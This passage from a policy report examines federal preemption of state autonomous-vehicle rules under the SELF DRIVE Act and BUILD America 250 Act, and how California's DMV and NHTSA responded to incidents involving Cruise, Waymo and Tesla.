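The effect on permits is much harder to predict. The Eno Center reads the bill as preempting state and local rules that prohibit the deployment of automated passenger vehicles. But neither version lists *operating* a vehicle among the activities that states may not prohibit. California could argue that a company remains free to sell its cars in the state and needs a permit only to let them drive themselves. The company could answer that putting a robotaxi on the road introduces it into interstate commerce. Existing federal law supports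 that answer, because Congress wrote the provision allowing road tests of noncompliant vehicles as an exception to the ban on introducing them into interstate commerce.

The substitute's protection for state control over operation would not settle the argument in California's favor. A rule about where robotaxis may pick up passengers would probably survive because it has little to do with how well the software drives. The DMV's deployment permit depends on a judgment of how well the software drives, so its survival is less certain. Congress could prevent years of litigation by saying whether states may require such permits.

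### State rules could fall before federal ones exist

Opponents object most strongly to the timing. The law would preempt state prohibitions as soon as it was in force and a manufacturer had developed a safety case. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases. If it missed that deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to two congressional committees. Its recommendations for standards specific to ADSs would not be due until four years after enactment.

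Democrats had reason to doubt the deadline. In their opening statements, Pallone (2026) said that many safety provisions of the 2021 infrastructure law remained unimplemented, and Schakowsky (2026) said NHTSA needed the resources to achieve strong safety outcomes.

Supporters can reply that the duty to develop a safety case would apply from the start, with civil penalties for violations. NHTSA could demand the safety case at any time and order recalls, and victims could sue. Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that Latta also presented the bill as a way to fill gaps in public safety rules. In Texas, the bill would add a requirement that the state does not impose, but in California it could replace a review before deployment with a document that regulators might never read. Congress could remove most of the objection by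 delaying preemption until NHTSA's standard takes effect.

### The vote and the highway bill

On February 10, 2026, a subcommittee voted 12 to 11 along party lines to send the bill to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. Briceno attributed the vote to the full committee, but the action log in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* shows that it took place in the subcommittee. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that Democrats considered the preemption clause premature.

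Supporters hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to a five-year highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the highway bill without it on May 22, by 62 votes to 2. The act was left out because passenger car safety falls under the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose members had not reached a bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite its title, the paper describes only this committee vote.

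The highway bill covers heavy automated trucks. Their manufacturers would need a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, which is a more concrete test than "unreasonable risk". Vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a human aboard.

The preemption clause in the BUILD America 250 Act is narrow. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the clause would confirm that the Transportation Department's existing but rarely used power extends to automated trucks. The department can set aside a state safety rule for commercial vehicles that is stricter than the federal rule or adds to it, but only if it finds that the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. Companies could not go to court to enforce the clause; the Federal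 Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the department's trucking regulator, would have to open a proceeding.

California's requirement of a million test miles for trucks would stand unless the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration made a case against it. The agency's best-known use of its power to override state truck safety rules was against California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. That decision survived in court partly because judges then deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which they no longer have to do. A U.S. House bill, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), more directly targeted state laws that require a human in an automated truck.

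Neither the highway bill nor the SELF DRIVE Act was law at the start of December 2026. As of November 6, the full House had not voted on the highway bill, and Davis (2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*) judged a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left. Congress had extended current highway programs only to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. The truck provisions have a better chance of returning, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from the highway bill in 2027.

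### A national standard without a new statute

In July 2026, the Transportation Department requested a pilot program that would override state law. NHTSA is also preparing a standard for how automated vehicles behave on the road, which could displace some state rules under current law. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to identify "behavioral competencies", devise tests for them and finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants requirements objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes.

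On July 30, NHTSA announced a consortium called A2SCEND to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. It has $5 million in federal funds over three years and works with an affiliate of SAE International. NHTSA wants the results to inform a single national standard and end the "patchwork" of state rules. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected, saying the consortium must not replace binding federal rules made through the normal public process.

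If NHTSA adopted one of the consortium's standards as a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), it would displace differing state standards under the existing preemption statute. The Eno Center writes that preempting state law would take action by Congress, which is true of the consortium's standards on their own, since they are not binding.

If NHTSA adopted a test of whether an ADS stops for a school bus with flashing lights, California could no longer make developers pass a stricter version. It could still ticket a robotaxi that drove past a school bus. A court would have to decide whether the DMV could refuse a developer a permit because its system drove poorly around school buses, even though the system had passed the federal test. NHTSA could improve the developer's chances in court by explaining in the rule that national uniformity is one of the rule's significant objectives.

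This route avoids the timing problem in the SELF DRIVE Act, because the federal standard has to come first. But the federal standard could be weaker than the state standard it displaces. States might also lose authority one subject at a time, sometimes through proposals meant to improve safety. In July 2026, for example, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring federal minimum standards for how automated vehicles interact with first responders. Depending on its final wording, the bill could limit the rules California has just written on the same subject.

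### Jobs and local control

Unions object to driverless trucks for economic as well as safety reasons. The Teamsters' lawsuit against California's truck rules alleges that the DMV failed to analyze the economic and human harms of driverless trucking. Individual drivers have also lobbied Congress, including one described in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) who urged members to reconsider the highway bill's provisions on automated trucks. The bill offers grants for training and jobs in trucking, but it would not require a human in most trucks. A federal safety standard can't settle the dispute over jobs, because even a perfectly safe driverless truck would replace a driver.

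City governments also have aims that a safety standard does not cover. The bill before the D.C. Council would allow commercial driverless service but cap the number of vehicles and tax each mile they drive, with the revenue going to public transit and a fund for workers. At a hearing in July, companies generally supported the bill but warned that the cap and the tax could hold back their business. The SELF DRIVE Act would leave congestion management to states and localities, so the District could more easily defend a cap whose stated purpose was to manage traffic than one meant to protect drivers' jobs.

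## Gaps between the two levels in the cases of Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in 2026. NHTSA handled the failures behind both actions mainly through recalls. Tesla's case differs because neither NHTSA nor state regulators reviewed its services in California and Texas in advance.

### Cruise in San Francisco

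On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise briefed regulators the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video that Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and it received the full video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.

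The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff did not tell the officials about the dragging, because they wanted them to learn of it from the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive them. Cruise paid for the report, so its finding on intent deserves less weight than its criticisms of the company.

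The written crash reports NHTSA received under its Standing General Order also left out the dragging. On October 16, the agency opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, and no regulator had stopped it from operating in Texas or Arizona, but two days later it paused driverless operations everywhere.

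The federal recall followed on November 7 and covered 950 vehicles. New software would keep a car still after a crash of this kind. Cruise estimated that, without the update, such an event might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. The DMV's concern about candor was broader than this one defect, because regulators rely on companies for most of what they know about a driverless system.

The penalties came later and were small:

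- In June 2024, the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500 over Cruise's failure to tell it promptly about the dragging.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It also had to submit a plan for better crash reporting and give the agency extra data for at least two years.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000 to defer prosecution.

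General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The suspension had kept Cruise from carrying paying passengers in its main market for more than a year, which probably hurt the business far more than the $2.1 million in penalties.

### Waymo on the freeways

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had changed its operations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

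Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On June 8, it decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. It began installing new software on June 16, resumed some freeway service on June 25, and finished the update on June 29. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in a letter asking Waymo to check that the details were correct. Waymo did not need the agency's approval of the fix before returning to the freeway.

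The problem came back when Waymo counted eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo released a software update on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

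On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California freeways, restricting both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). When the DMV announced the order on November 17, Waymo said it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists those as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist in the car.

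Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. Each appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the software fix for the second recall on November 6.

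At the end of November, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways and the company had no final fix for closed lanes. The DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has not set a date for a decision.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It also reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November. But cars with a low overall crash rate can still endanger one group, in this case road workers. If each entry carried the same independent risk, 11 entries without a collision would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision rate of almost one in four.

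### What each level saw and could do

| | DMV on Cruise | NHTSA on Cruise | DMV on Waymo's freeway driving | NHTSA on Waymo's freeway driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | A video briefing, then the full video 11 days after the crash | Crash reports that omitted the dragging | Incidents on two Bay Area freeways, after earlier fixes | Waymo's recall reports |
| How fast action came | Suspension after 22 days | Investigation after 14 days, recall after 36 | Ban 6 days after the Burlingame incident | Recall 14 days after the Burlingame incident |
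| Could it stop the driving? | Yes, at once | Not at once | Yes, at once | Not at once |
| How far the action reached | California | Nationwide | California freeways | Nationwide |

Federal and state regulators both depended heavily on what the companies told them. NHTSA was at a particular disadvantage with Waymo, because a car that drives through a row of cones may not hit anything, and the incident may never appear in a crash report. California's routine reports could miss it too, but state highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 saw the car's behavior themselves.

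The times in the table make the DMV look faster, but they are measured from the incidents that led it to act. In May, Waymo's own safety committee stopped the freeway driving within a day, before either regulator ordered anything. The DMV imposed its ban only after the same kind of failure recurred in the fall.

The DMV could stop the driving because it controls the permit. If a company refuses a recall, NHTSA must make its case for a defect and let the company respond before ordering one. That process suits a faulty part in a million privately owned cars, but it is slow for a robotaxi fleet that might enter another construction zone the same night. The DMV's power to restrict permits also proved useful. It suspended all of Cruise's driverless service in 2023, but left Waymo's city service running in 2026.

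The DMV's orders applied only in California. The companies chose to pause nationwide, and a company less willing to do so could have kept driving in Phoenix or Austin until officials there acted. A recall covers every affected vehicle wherever it operates, so it can correct the problem nationwide if the fix works.

### The school-bus recall

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether one of Waymo's earlier fixes had worked. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, it rolled out software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo describes this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

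NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas could not use its new authorization law to require the suspension because the law was not yet enforceable.

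On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)).

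Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. The lack of citations is also weak evidence, since schools close for the summer and police do not see every violation. Comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update would be much more informative.

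NHTSA opened its query almost a year after Waymo finished the update, and the cars kept driving past schools in the meantime. This delay is a problem whatever the agency finds. A state that could restrict service near schools would not have to wait for the query to end.

### Tesla's supervised rides in California

In July 2025, Tesla began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars that used its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, with an employee behind the wheel. Tesla classifies the software as Level 2 driver assistance, so the employee was legally the driver and the service needed only the CPUC permit that limousine firms hold. As of early 2026, Tesla had not applied to the DMV to test without a driver.

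Tesla could therefore charge for rides that looked much like the free test rides in a Level 4 car with a safety driver. It also did not have to give the DMV the safety case description and failure reports that such tests require.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, criticized this distinction in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022), before the ride service existed. They argued that California should look at what a manufacturer is designing its software to do. By their reasoning, if Tesla is developing a car that will drive itself, its road trials test an automated system even while a human supervises.

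Tesla says that its software needs constant supervision and that a licensed driver remains responsible. Level 2 systems are still subject to oversight. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. The DMV can also act against misleading advertising. In December 2025, it ruled against Tesla's use of the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and Tesla later changed its marketing.

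Tesla's answer is convincing for private owners, because a state could hardly require a testing permit from everyone who buys driver assistance. It is weaker for a commercial fleet whose paid drivers supervise the software all day. Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe showed that such supervision can fail. California could require mileage and failure reports from these fleets without treating every Tesla on the road as a test vehicle.

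### The Cybercab in Austin

Tesla designed its Cybercab to drive without human supervision and left out the steering wheel and pedals. Unlike Zoox, Tesla deployed its vehicle without a federal exemption. By September 2026, NHTSA was investigating the Austin deployment, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, considered the investigation a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". She thought NHTSA had made clear through the Zoox case that it expected developers of driverless vehicles to seek exemptions.

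In Tesla's defense, federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and an investigation is not a finding that a certification was wrong. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards at issue, and said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once it finished. But the current standards still apply until they are changed. The brake standard requires a foot pedal, so Tesla would have to explain how a car without one complies.

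Texas did not fill the gap in federal oversight, because its authorization, like federal certification, relies on the company's own statements. A doubtful certification can therefore be accepted at both levels until someone investigates.

### Cities and emergency scenes

California cities deal with stalled robotaxis and blocked fire engines, but they can't decide how many robotaxis operate or where. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand paid service in San Francisco over the city's objections, although the fire department had already logged 55 cases of interference by driverless cars that year. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet.

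NHTSA came to share the fire department's concern. On July 8, 2026, it wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). It called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare. The agency summoned developers to meetings that month and threatened enforcement, but the letter didn't set a deadline for a fix or limit where the cars could drive.

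San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, turned to Congress later in July, backing Representative Mullin's bill on first responders after Waymo cars contributed to disruption on July 4 and malfunctioned during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). In November, transportation officials in San Diego called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

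Companies reply that a robotaxi may cross several cities on one trip and cannot follow a different permit system in each. State legislators have been reluctant to change the arrangement. In 2024, a committee weakened a bill that would have let cities regulate robotaxi services, and its sponsor, state senator Dave Cortese, withdrew it.

The companies have a strong objection to local safety approvals, since few cities could judge the software, but a much weaker one to local control of a street during a parade or a fire. California's geofencing messages already help with emergencies, and its police notices help with single violations. For lasting problems, such as cars that regularly block a bus route, a city still has to persuade the DMV to restrict the service.
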